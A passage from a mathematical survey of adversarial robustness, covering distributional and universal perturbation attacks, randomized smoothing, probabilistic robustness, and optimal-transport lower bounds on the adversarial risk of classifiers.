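In finance, the smooth loss can be the quantity that matters rather than a substitute for accuracy. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* studies networks that decide how much of an asset a seller of options should hold each trading day to offset possible losses. The inputs are price and variance paths simulated with the Heston model, in which volatility changes randomly. The loss is conditional value-at-risk.

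With this loss, an attacker has a strong reason to share a budget across paths, because a small change to a path affects the average of the worst outcomes only if the path leads to one of them. If the loss averages the worst 10% of outcomes and the gradient norms on those paths are equal, then by the first-order formula a $W_2$ attack does $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times as much damage as a pointwise attack with the same small budget.

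The study adapts W-PGD to price paths and adds a variant that treats the size and direction of each path's perturbation as separate variables. It measures distance as the largest change to the price on any day. The table gives the hedging loss when the attacker may change only prices and when it may also change the variance.

| Budget | Prices, W-PGD | Prices, variant | Prices and variance, variant |
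|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.928 | 1.928 | 1.928 |
| 0.01 | 1.964 | 1.964 | 1.966 |
| 0.1 | 2.437 | 2.447 | 2.466 |
| 0.5 | 7.541 | 8.075 | 7.739 |

A budget of 0.1 raises the loss by about 27%, and a budget of 0.5 more than quadruples it. In the last row, the loss in the last column is lower than the one next to it. The search must have missed the worst case there, because an attacker who may change both series can always leave the variance alone. These losses are lower bounds on the worst case, just as the accuracies for images are upper bounds.

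Training on perturbed paths also reduced the loss on unperturbed paths when there was little training data. With 5,000 training paths, the average loss on a million new paths from the same model was 6.21 after ordinary training and 2.86 after training against attacks on prices and variance. With 100,000 training paths, both losses were close to 1.95. This fits the other use of a Wasserstein ball, which is to protect against a sample too small to represent its source.

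The evidence from real markets is more limited, with one price path for each of five companies from March 2020 onwards. Adversarial training improved the result for all five companies when the simulated training data had fixed parameters, but for only three when the parameters already varied.

### Learning a worst-case map for new inputs

The attacks so far perturb particular images or paths, and a new input requires another search. *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* instead trains a neural network to represent a map $T$ that can perturb any input. In place of a fixed $W_2$ budget, it puts a price on movement and maximizes

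$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\ell(T(x))-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|T(x)-x\|^2\Big],$$

where $\ell(T(x))$ is the loss at the perturbed input and a larger $\gamma$ makes movement cheaper. The network consists of blocks trained one after another. Existing methods that compute a discrete worst-case distribution can need a linear program with about $n^2$ variables for $n$ examples, or 25 million for 5,000 examples.

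A map can't split an input's mass, but this is no restriction if $P$ has a density. Brenier's theorem then guarantees that the optimal $W_2$ transport plan to any other distribution with finite variance is a map. Splitting is needed only when a finite sample concentrates mass at single points.

For classification error, however, the best map is generally not continuous. The greedy attacker moves inputs just below the cutoff distance all the way to the decision boundary and leaves those just above the cutoff in place. The flow network produces a continuous, invertible map, which can only approximate this jump.

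## Attacks that use one perturbation or a random one for every example

An attacker who has to choose a perturbation without looking at the example can never do more damage than a pointwise attacker with the same budget, and usually does much less. Let $\Delta$ be the set of allowed perturbations, such as all shifts of length at most $\varepsilon$, and suppose the attacker adds the same $\delta$ to every input. Then

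$$\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The proof follows the second half of the earlier proof for $W_\infty$. Under any fixed $\delta$, the loss on each example is at most its supremum over $\Delta$, and averaging over examples preserves the inequality.

An attacker who draws $\delta$ at random is weaker still, because the expected risk is then an average of the risks under shared perturbations, and an average can't exceed their supremum.

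In the earlier example with equal numbers of "positive" inputs at 1 and "negative" inputs at −1, a classifier with its threshold at 0 has these error rates when the budget is 1.2:

| Choice of perturbation | Shift | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored to each example | −1.2 for inputs at 1, +1.2 for inputs at −1 | 100% |
| One for all examples | −1.2 for every input | 50% |
| Random | Uniform between −1.2 and 1.2 | 8.3% |

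A random shift pushes an input at 1 across the threshold only if the shift is between −1.2 and −1, which is one twelfth of its range (0.2 out of 2.4). Using one random shift for all examples gives the same expected error rate as drawing a new one for each example, but the result varies more. With a single shared shift, the error rate is 50% one time in six and zero otherwise.

A shared perturbation can do about as much damage as separate ones if the same perturbation is the worst for almost every example. For a linear classifier with two labels, one shift is the worst for all positive inputs, and the opposite shift is the worst for all negative inputs. This conflict between the classes is the only reason a shared perturbation is weaker. With many classes, the conflict can almost disappear. If a data set has 1,000 equally common labels and one perturbation pushes every image towards the same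 label, up to 99.9% of the answers could be wrong.

### Universal perturbations of images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that a single faint pattern, added to almost any photograph, changes the label that a neural network gives it. Their algorithm starts with $v=0$ and goes through a sample of images. If adding $v$ already changes the label of image $x_i$, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it looks for the smallest extra perturbation $\Delta v_i$ that carries $x_i+v$ across a decision boundary, and updates

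$$v\leftarrow\Pi(v+\Delta v_i),$$

where $\Pi$ projects the result back to the allowed size. An update for one image can undo the effect on another, so the algorithm repeats the pass until $v$ changes the labels of a chosen share of the sample. It doesn't look for the most damaging shared perturbation, so its success rates are lower bounds on what such an attack can do.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet training images to build each perturbation and tested it on 50,000 others. With a limit of 10 on the change to any pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the perturbations changed the following shares of labels:

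| Network | Perturbation built on the same network | Perturbation built on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% |

These figures are fooling ratios, which measure how often the predicted label changes, not how often it is wrong. A prediction can change from one wrong label to another, or from a wrong label to the right one. If the clean error rate is $e$ and the fooling ratio is $F$, the error rate under attack lies between $F-e$ and $F+e$.

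The perturbations sent most images to a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the image space. This fits the argument about many classes, since one perturbation can work on images with different labels if it pushes them all towards the same wrong label. The dominant labels may also explain why a perturbation can be built from so few images. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation built from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the labels of over 30% of new images.

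Training on universal perturbations helped only a little. After five more passes through a training set that included perturbed images, a newly built perturbation still fooled VGG-F on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%.

Later methods build stronger perturbations. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) describes a perturbation built on AlexNet that had a fooling ratio of 97.19% on that network and between 38.91% and 68.20% on four other networks. The 2016 algorithm reached 84.28% on AlexNet and between 22.11% and 39.17% on the others. The difference on AlexNet was larger when only 500 images were available, with the newer method reaching 96.13% and the 2016 algorithm 48.67%.

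So on ordinary networks, a good shared perturbation is nearly as effective as one tailored to each example. For comparison, *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that the strongest of five PGD settings cut the accuracy of eight ImageNet models to between 0.14% and 1.20%. The networks and attack settings differ from those used to test shared perturbations, so these numbers don't measure the exact gap.

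The gap can be wider when the attacker has less freedom. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) tested a detector of AI-generated images against attacks that could alter only a band at the top or bottom of the picture. One shared perturbation made the detector accept about 35% of the generated images as real, and perturbations optimized for each image succeeded more often.

Attackers may still prefer a shared perturbation because they can prepare it in advance. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) builds one for models that track objects through a video. The attacker needs full access to a model to build the perturbation, but can then apply it to each video without further access or new optimization.

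Other attacks don't need access to the target model. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP, a public model that matches images to text, to build perturbations that make a classifier predict a chosen label. These perturbations succeeded on 84% to 90% of images against three classifiers trained on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 object categories. The perturbations released for other data sets have limits of 16/255 or 32/255 per pixel, well above the 10/255 of the 2016 experiments. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports single perturbations that work across data sets, models and tasks, including on models that combine vision and language.

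### A choice of noise distributions for each example

Between random noise and a pointwise attack, there is room for an attacker who picks a kind of noise for each example but not the exact perturbation. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2025, give each input $x$ a family $\mathcal{U}(x)$ of distributions over perturbed inputs. The attacker picks the worst member $u$, and chance then determines the perturbed input $z$. The loss of a classifier $h$ is

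$$\mathrm{DAL}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{u\in\mathcal{U}(x)}\ \Pr_{z\sim u}\big(h(z)\ne y\big)\Big].$$

If $\mathcal{U}(x)$ has only one member, the loss is the error rate under random noise. If it contains a point mass at every allowed input, the loss is the adversarial risk. Otherwise, the loss is at least the error rate under any single member, and at most the adversarial risk if the noise stays within the perturbation set. The attacker chooses for each example separately and has no shared budget, so despite the name, this is not a distributional attack in the sense used above.

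In the example with inputs at 1 and −1, suppose we divide the range of shifts from −1.2 to 1.2 into $k$ equal intervals. The attacker picks an interval for each input, and the shift is drawn at random from it. The error rate is 8.3% with one interval, 16.7% with two, and 33.3% with four. With twelve it is 100%, because the attacker can pick the interval from −1.2 to −1 for inputs at 1 and the interval from 1 to 1.2 for inputs at −1.

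Ahmadi and colleagues prove that a learner can estimate this loss from a finite sample. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the set of classifiers under consideration, which is the largest number of points that these classifiers can label in every possible way. Suppose each family has at most $k$ members, and the learner draws $m$ perturbed inputs from each member for each of $n$ clean examples. For two labels, a tolerance $\tau$ and a failure probability $\beta$, sample sizes of the order

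$$m\sim\frac{1}{\tau^2}\log\frac1\tau,\qquad n\sim\frac{1}{\tau^2}\Big[d\,\log\frac{mk}{\tau}+\log\frac1\beta\Big]$$

are enough. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the loss on the sample is then within $\tau$ of the true loss for every classifier in the set at once.

The bound depends on the number of distributions $k$ only through its logarithm. The perturbed sample has $nmk$ points, and classifiers with VC dimension $d$ can label $N$ points in at most about $N^d$ ways, so the logarithm of the number of labelings grows like $d\log k$. The amount of computation grows faster with $k$, since the learner has to process all $nmk$ points.

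No such guarantee holds for pointwise attacks with arbitrary perturbation sets. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a 2019 construction by Montasser and colleagues in which the set of classifiers has finite VC dimension, but no method that must choose from that set can learn to resist the attack.

### Randomized smoothing as a special case

The guarantee also covers an infinite family if every member is within total variation distance $\tau'$ of one of a few representatives. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Training on the representatives alone then adds at most $\tau'$ to the error bound.

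Ahmadi and colleagues apply this to randomized smoothing, a defense that adds noise to the input before classifying it. As *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) defines it, the smoothed classifier returns the label that a base classifier $f$ gives most often under Gaussian noise:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I).$$

An attacker who moves $x$ to $x'$ only shifts the center of the noise, so one representative, the Gaussian around $x$, is enough, and $k=1$. If the attacker can move $x$ by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$, the total variation distance between the original and shifted Gaussians is at most $2\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For $\varepsilon=\sigma/2$, this bound is about 0.197, so a base classifier with a 5% error rate under noise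 around clean inputs has an error rate of at most 24.7% when an attacker shifts the noise.

The bound applies to the average over noisy copies, but the smoothed classifier takes a majority vote, which can be correct even when the base classifier gets many copies wrong. If the base classifier gets 5% of the noisy copies of one example wrong, the total variation argument guarantees a correct vote for attacks up to about $1.20\sigma$. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves a tight guarantee for Gaussian noise, which raises this limit to about $1.64\sigma$. That guarantee applies to individual inputs, whereas the bound of Ahmadi and colleagues applies to the average over the population.

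Ahmadi and colleagues also show how to remove the randomness by drawing the noise once, in advance, and taking a majority vote over the fixed draws. In their CIFAR-10 test, the random element was a set of filters inside the network. Eleven networks with fixed filters were 63.02% accurate under PGD, compared with 62.49% for one network with a majority vote over 30 fresh draws. Combining eleven separately trained networks could by itself explain this small gain. Accuracy under AutoAttack was higher, at 66.96% for the eleven networks and 65.91% for the single network, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack. It must have missed errors that PGD found, so true robust accuracy is probably lower than these figures.

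### Correct answers on all but a small fraction of perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that pointwise robustness is too demanding because a few rare perturbations determine the result. They count an example as a failure only if more than a fraction $\rho$ of random perturbations cause an error:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big(\Pr_{\delta\sim r}\big(h(x+\delta)\ne y\big)>\rho\Big),$$

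where $r$ is a distribution on the allowed perturbations, usually uniform. In the example with inputs at 1 and −1, 8.3% of the shifts cause an error on each input. The failure rate is therefore zero for $\rho=0.1$ and 100% for $\rho=0.05$, while the average error under random noise is 8.3% in both cases.

In high dimensions, probabilistic robustness is far easier to achieve than pointwise robustness. Suppose a linear classifier faces perturbations drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon$. An input must be more than $\varepsilon$ from the decision boundary to resist every perturbation. To resist 99% of them, it must be about $0.98\varepsilon$ away in one dimension, but only about $0.04\varepsilon$ away in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, because almost all random directions are nearly parallel to the boundary. For two normally distributed classes, Robey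 and colleagues prove that the gap between a linear classifier's best probabilistic risk and best clean risk shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, for any fixed $0 < \rho \leq 1/2$.

Their training method draws random perturbations of each image and minimizes the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of them, the conditional value-at-risk. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, they report these accuracies:

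| Training | Clean | Under PGD | Correct on at least 99% of random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The method keeps nearly all of the clean accuracy and does best against random perturbations, but it offers no protection from an attacker who can search for the worst perturbation.

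Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) retested the method in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models. They conclude that adversarial training generally gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed for that purpose, and suggest that there may be little practical need for those methods. They also object that Robey and colleagues' code includes images that the network already gets wrong without any perturbation, and argue that an answer that stays wrong under noise shouldn't count as robust.

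The published formula, however, counts such an image as a failure, because the prediction has to match the true label. The benchmark leaves these images out, which raises the score and favors networks with low clean accuracy. Multiplying the benchmark's scores by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly both without noise and on at least 99% of random perturbations. The table gives this share for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with random perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

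| Training | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Benchmark score | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| Probabilistically robust | 89.91% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82.2% |

Adversarial training has the highest benchmark score but the lowest result when measured as a share of all images. Its 82.2% is close to the 82.32% that Robey and colleagues found, but their own method reached only 83.2% in the retest, compared with the 88.55% they reported. This put it behind ordinary training and well behind simply using uniform noise. Their method was also slower in the retest, taking 61 seconds per pass through the data compared with 30 for PGD training, although they had claimed it required considerably less computation.

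Adversarial training does better than probabilistically robust training when the noise is larger. With random perturbations of up to 0.12, PGD-trained networks classify an average of 79.5% of images correctly both before and after the noise is added, compared with 61.4% for networks given probabilistically robust training. These figures are also corrected for clean accuracy.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses noisy gradient steps to search for harmful perturbations and gives less weight to those with the highest loss. For a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10, the probability of a correct answer under Gaussian noise at a scale of 0.2 was 80.62%, compared with 77.03% after PGD training. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, but accuracy under a PGD attack was 32.53%, compared with 45.80% after PGD training.

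## The best possible classifier when the data distribution is known

So far the attacker has searched for the errors of a fixed classifier. A defender who knows the data distribution can choose the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk, called the ideal adversarial predictor. No training method can produce a classifier with adversarial risk below this minimum, $R^*_\varepsilon$, however much data or computing power it uses.

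A best reply is the strongest attack on a particular classifier. The attacker chooses it after seeing the classifier's decision boundary, and it can be useless against a defender who expects it. A least favorable attack maximizes the lowest error that any classifier can achieve, even if the defender chooses the classifier after seeing the attacked data.

### Pairs of inputs that no classifier can tell apart

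Suppose two classes are equally common, with input distributions $p_0$ for "negative" and $p_1$ for "positive". As noted earlier, a pointwise attacker can force an error on one of two oppositely labeled inputs within $2\varepsilon$ of each other by moving both to their midpoint. Now pair all the mass of $p_0$ with all the mass of $p_1$ through a coupling $\pi$. Each pair within $2\varepsilon$ produces at least one error in two examples, so the strongest bound comes from the coupling with the fewest distant pairs:

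$$D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)=\inf_{\pi}\ \Pr_{(x_0,x_1)\sim\pi}\big(d(x_0,x_1)>2\varepsilon\big).$$

This is an optimal transport cost in which moves of up to $2\varepsilon$ are free and longer ones cost 1. It determines the lowest adversarial risk exactly:

$$R^*_\varepsilon=\tfrac12\big(1-D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)\big).$$

The result comes from *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019). *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a shorter proof for classifiers with closed decision regions. When $\varepsilon=0$, the formula gives the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can reach on clean data.

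The pairs show that the risk can't be lower than this. To show that a classifier can reach it, Pydi and Jog use Strassen's theorem, which rewrites the transport cost as

$$D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)=\sup_{A\text{ closed}}\big\{p_1(A)-p_0(A^{2\varepsilon})\big\},$$

where $A^{2\varepsilon}$ contains every point within $2\varepsilon$ of $A$. Take a region $A$ that comes close to the supremum, and let the classifier answer "positive" at every point within $\varepsilon$ of $A$. Positive inputs in $A$ are then safe, because the attacker can't move them out of the "positive" region. Negative inputs are in danger only if they lie within $2\varepsilon$ of $A$. The adversarial risk is therefore at most $\tfrac12[1-p_1(A)+p_0(A^{2\varepsilon})]$, which is as close to $\tfrac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$ as one likes.

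In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog also describe $D_\varepsilon$ from the attacker's side, as the smallest total variation distance between a distribution within $W_\infty$ distance $\varepsilon$ of $p_0$ and one within the same distance of $p_1$. The attacker moves the two classes to overlap as much as the budget allows, and $R^*_\varepsilon$ is the Bayes error for the resulting distributions. If one class is more common, the attacker needs partners only for the rarer class and may take them from any part of the other. With classes in the ratio 3 to 1 and a partner for every rare example, the lowest possible error under attack is 25%, which the defender reaches by always predicting the more common label.

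For a finite data set, computing $D_\varepsilon$ is a matching problem. The goal is to pair as many positive examples as possible with negative examples within $2\varepsilon$ of them, using each example at most once. If each class has $N$ examples and the largest matching has $M$ pairs, the lowest robust error on the set is $M/(2N)$.

Bhagoji and colleagues computed this floor for 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a limit (the budget) on the Euclidean size of the perturbation. Adversarially trained networks had errors above the floor, and the gap grew with the budget, most of all on CIFAR-10. Training no longer converged at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The true gap may be smaller, because a classifier can fit the peculiarities of a sample, so the floor for a sample is on average no higher than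 the floor for the population.

### Two normally distributed classes

Suppose positive inputs follow $\mathcal N(+1,1)$, negative inputs follow $\mathcal N(-1,1)$, both classes are equally common, and the budget is 0.3. Without an attack, "positive" is the more likely label exactly when $x>0$, so the best classifier has its threshold at 0. It misclassifies a positive input when $x<0$, which happens with probability $\Phi(-1)=15.9\%$, where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. By symmetry, the error rate on negative inputs is the same.

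If the attacker shifts every input by 0.3 towards the other class, the classes become $\mathcal N(+0.7,1)$ and $\mathcal N(-0.7,1)$. The best classifier for these distributions still has its threshold at 0, and its error is $\Phi(-0.7)=24.2\%$. No classifier has a lower error on the shifted data, so $R^*_\varepsilon$ is at least 24.2%.

A best reply to the threshold at 0 can move far fewer inputs. The attacker moves only the positive inputs between 0 and 0.3, which make up 8.3% of their class, to the left by 0.3, and the negative inputs between −0.3 and 0 to the right by 0.3. The classifier now misclassifies every positive input that started below 0.3, which is $\Phi(0.3-1)=\Phi(-0.7)=24.2\%$ of the class. No attack with this budget can do more damage to this classifier, so $R^*_\varepsilon$ is also at most 24.2%, and the threshold at 0 is the ideal adversarial predictor.

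A defender who knows that this economical attack is coming can make far fewer errors. After the attack, the strip from −0.3 to 0 contains only positive inputs, because the attacker has moved all the negative inputs out and added more positive inputs to those already there. The strip from 0 to 0.3 likewise contains only negative inputs. The defender swaps the predicted labels in the two strips and keeps the old predictions elsewhere. The only remaining errors are positive inputs below −0.3 and negative inputs above 0.3, which make up $\Phi(-1.3)=9.7\%$ of all inputs. This is less than the clean Bayes error, because the attacker has sorted the inputs near the threshold by label.

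| Attack | Error of the threshold at 0 | Lowest error of any classifier on the attacked data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Only inputs within 0.3 of the threshold | 24.2% | 9.7% |
| Every input shifted by 0.3 | 24.2% | 24.2% |

If the attacker can respond, swapping the labels raises the adversarial risk to $\Phi(-0.4)=34.5\%$, because every positive-class input up to 0.6 is then within 0.3 of a point that the classifier labels negative.

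Once the budget reaches 1, half the distance between the means, the attacker can make the two classes indistinguishable. The lowest possible adversarial risk is then 50%, which a classifier achieves by always giving the same answer. With a budget of 1.5, the threshold at 0 would have an adversarial risk of $\Phi(0.5)=69.1\%$.

The classifier that is best on clean data is not always the ideal adversarial predictor. Suppose both classes have mean 0, but one has a standard deviation of 2 and the other of 1. The best classifier gives the label of the wider class when $|x|\ge m$. The 2019 paper by Pydi and Jog shows that under attack the best $m$ satisfies

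$$f(m+\varepsilon)=g(m-\varepsilon),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the densities of the wide and the narrow class. Inputs at these two points can just reach the boundary, so at the best $m$, moving the boundary slightly protects as much of one class as it exposes of the other. Without an attack, $m$ is 1.36. With a budget of 0.3, it is 1.92, and the adversarial risk is 41.9%, compared with 44.1% for the old boundary.

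When the data has several features, an attack can make some of them useless. Bhagoji and colleagues show that for two normally distributed classes with opposite means and the same covariance matrix, a linear classifier is optimal, and moving each class by a constant vector is a least favorable attack. If the features are independent with variance 1 and the attacker can change each by up to $\varepsilon$, the attack moves each feature's mean towards zero by $\varepsilon$, or to zero if the mean is already closer than that. Suppose the means are $(1,\,0.2)$ and $(-1,\,-0.2)$ and the budget is 0.3. The Bayes error on clean data is 15.4%. The attack moves the second feature's mean to 0 in both classes and the first feature's means to 0.7 and $-0.7$, so the lowest possible adversarial risk is again 24.2%. The best classifier for clean data has a higher adversarial risk, 25.2%, because it uses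 the second feature, which the optimal classifier under attack ignores.

### Who moves first

Write $e(A,Q)$ for the error on attacked data $Q$ of the classifier that answers "positive" in region $A$, and let $Q$ range over the attacks within the budget. Then

$$\sup_{Q}\ \inf_{A}\ e(A,Q)\ \le\ \inf_{A}\ \sup_{Q}\ e(A,Q)=R^*_\varepsilon.$$

The attacker commits first on the left side of the inequality, and the defender commits first on the right. The inequality holds because moving second is never a disadvantage. In the Gaussian example, both sides equal 24.2%. The threshold at 0 and the attack that shifts every input form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. The threshold and the economical attack are not an equilibrium, because the defender would gain by swapping the labels near 0.

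Pydi and Jog prove in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that the two sides are equal and an equilibrium exists for two classes in Euclidean space, with the 0-1 loss and no restriction on the decision region. The result also covers classes of unequal size. In more general spaces where any two points have a midpoint, they prove that the two sides are equal but not that a best region exists, though each player can still get arbitrarily close to the optimum.

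The same equilibrium follows from a theorem about surrogate losses, which are the smoother losses that training algorithms minimize in place of the error rate. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) derives it from a surrogate that is never below the 0-1 loss but gives the same value when the attacker moves first. This attacker-first value is at most the lowest adversarial error, which is at most the lowest adversarial surrogate risk. By the minimax theorem for the surrogate, the lowest adversarial surrogate risk equals the attacker-first value, so all three quantities are equal.

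*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves, for a broad family of surrogates, that it doesn't matter whether the classifier or the attacker chooses first and that both have optimal choices. It also shows that certain attacks are the strongest possible against every function that minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk. Because these attacks depend on the data and not on the model, they might explain why a perturbation built for one network often fools another. The explanation is tentative because trained networks only approximate a minimizer.

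*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) suggests replacing adversarial training on normal data with ordinary training on adversarially altered data. In the Gaussian example, this works with the least favorable attack, because the best classifier for the shifted data is the threshold at 0. With the economical attack, it would produce the classifier with swapped labels, whose adversarial risk is 34.5%. Standard adversarial training recomputes the perturbations as the network changes, so it doesn't depend on a single fixed attack. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest instead optimizing the network and the perturbations together.

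### Existence and uniqueness of the best classifier

Without an attacker, a best classifier always exists, because the defender can pick the more likely label at each input separately. As Frank and Niles-Weed point out, this doesn't work for adversarial risk, because changing the answer at one point affects every example within $\varepsilon$ of it. Bhagoji and colleagues' 2019 theorem includes the existence of a best classifier under attack, and Frank and Niles-Weed credit Awasthi and colleagues, Bungert and colleagues, and Pydi and Jog with further proofs in 2021, under different assumptions.

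Best classifiers can also be combined. If $A$ and $B$ are both best regions for the answer "positive", so are $A\cup B$ and $A\cap B$, as *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) reports. This follows from the 2-alternating property described earlier, which gives

$$R_\varepsilon(A\cup B)+R_\varepsilon(A\cap B)\le R_\varepsilon(A)+R_\varepsilon(B)=2R^*_\varepsilon.$$

Neither term on the left can be below $R^*_\varepsilon$, so both must equal it.

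A best classifier need not be unique. Some differences between best classifiers are trivial, because answers at points that no attacked input can reach never affect the risk. But two best classifiers can also disagree everywhere, as "always positive" and "always negative" do in the Gaussian example with a budget above 1. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) states that for two normal distributions with the same variance, the best classifier is unique, apart from trivial differences, exactly when the budget is less than half the distance between the means. In the Gaussian example, it is therefore unique at a budget of 0.3. For another distribution, the best classifier is unique on clean data but never under attack, however small the budget. When uniqueness holds for well-behaved distributions in general is still an open problem.

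The same paper links uniqueness to whether minimizing a convex surrogate also minimizes the adversarial error. Minimizing the surrogate can fail to do so in the Gaussian example with a budget of 1. The attacker can merge the classes, so no classifier has a worst-case cross-entropy below $\log 2$. A classifier whose score alternates between $+\delta$ and $-\delta$ on intervals of length 1 has an adversarial error of 100%, because the attacker can always reach a score with the wrong sign. But its worst-case cross-entropy is only $\log(1+e^{\delta})$, which approaches the optimum $\log 2$ as $\delta$ shrinks. A training algorithm could therefore get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss with twice the lowest possible error.

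### When randomizing helps the defender

A defender can also draw the classifier at random for each input. This can help only if the attacker has to choose the perturbation before seeing the draw. Randomizing never helps for two classes in Euclidean space when each example's perturbation is limited and the decision region is unrestricted. This is because every deterministic classifier has an error of at least $R^*_\varepsilon$ under the attacker's equilibrium choice, and so does every mixture of them.

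Restricting the defender's options changes this. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) give an example with all negative inputs at 0, half of the positive inputs at −1 and half at 1. The classes are equally common, and the budget is 1. One classifier answers "positive" only below −½, and the other does so only above ½. Each has an adversarial risk of 100%. If the defender picks between them by coin toss, the attacker must guess whether to move a negative input to −1 or to 1 and fails half the time, so the risk falls to 75%. But a defender free to use any classifier could always answer "positive" and have a risk of 50%, which no mixture can beat.

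Their main theorem covers any family of classifiers, such as neural networks with a given architecture, provided the loss is bounded and upper semi-continuous. If the defender may randomize over the family, the optimal risk is the same whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A least favorable attack exists, and some mixture of classifiers comes arbitrarily close to the optimal risk, even if none attains it. Randomizing therefore helps exactly when the best single classifier in the family has a higher risk than the attacker can guarantee by moving first.

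*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies a related problem, in which people alter their own data to get a favorable decision. It shows that randomizing helps in this problem if the best risk is above zero and two of the best deterministic classifiers have no best response in common. The two classifiers of Meunier and colleagues fit this pattern, since no single move of a negative input fools both.

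Randomizing can also help when the attacker has a shared budget. In the Gaussian example, a $W_1$ budget of 0.3 raises the error of the threshold at 0 to 60.2%, which is worse than the 50% error of a constant answer. Suppose instead that the probability of answering "positive" rises linearly from 0 at $x=-1.4$ to 1 at $x=1.4$. The clean error is 22.4%. Because the transition is gradual, there is no boundary where a small movement completely changes the answer. Moving an input by a distance $t$ raises its chance of an error by at most $t/2.8$, so an average movement of 0.3 adds at most 10.7 points, for a total of at most 33.1%. Pydi and Jog note a similar contrast with earlier work in which the attacker's movement is penalized instead of capped, and no equilibrium with a deterministic classifier exists.

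With three or more classes, randomizing can help even against a pointwise attacker and with no restriction on the classifier. Put three equally common labels at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and let the budget be 1.1. The attacker can move examples from any two corners to the midpoint between them, but can't move examples from all three to the same point, because even the center is about 1.15 from each corner. A deterministic classifier can protect only one label, because it can give only one answer at the midpoint between two corners, so its error is at least two thirds. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels wherever their perturbation sets overlap is right at least half the time. The attacker can keep any classifier from doing better than that by sending half of each class to each of its two midpoints.

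*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) treats such problems for classifiers that output a probability for each label. For the 0-1 loss, it starts from an earlier result in which the attacker moves the classes to minimize the mass of the smallest measure covering all of them. That minimum mass is the accuracy of the best classifier. In the triangle, each midpoint receives one sixth of the total mass from each of two labels, so the covering measure has mass $3\cdot\tfrac16=\tfrac12$.

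Their new results extend this to a broad family of convex losses. For cross-entropy, a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces the strict covering requirement, and their experiments give tighter lower bounds on the adversarial cross-entropy than the 0-1 theory does. For a finite data set, the calculation is a finite convex problem. Ignoring interactions among larger groups of classes reduces the computation and still gives a valid lower bound, though it may be looser.

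## The best possible estimator when only a class of distributions is known

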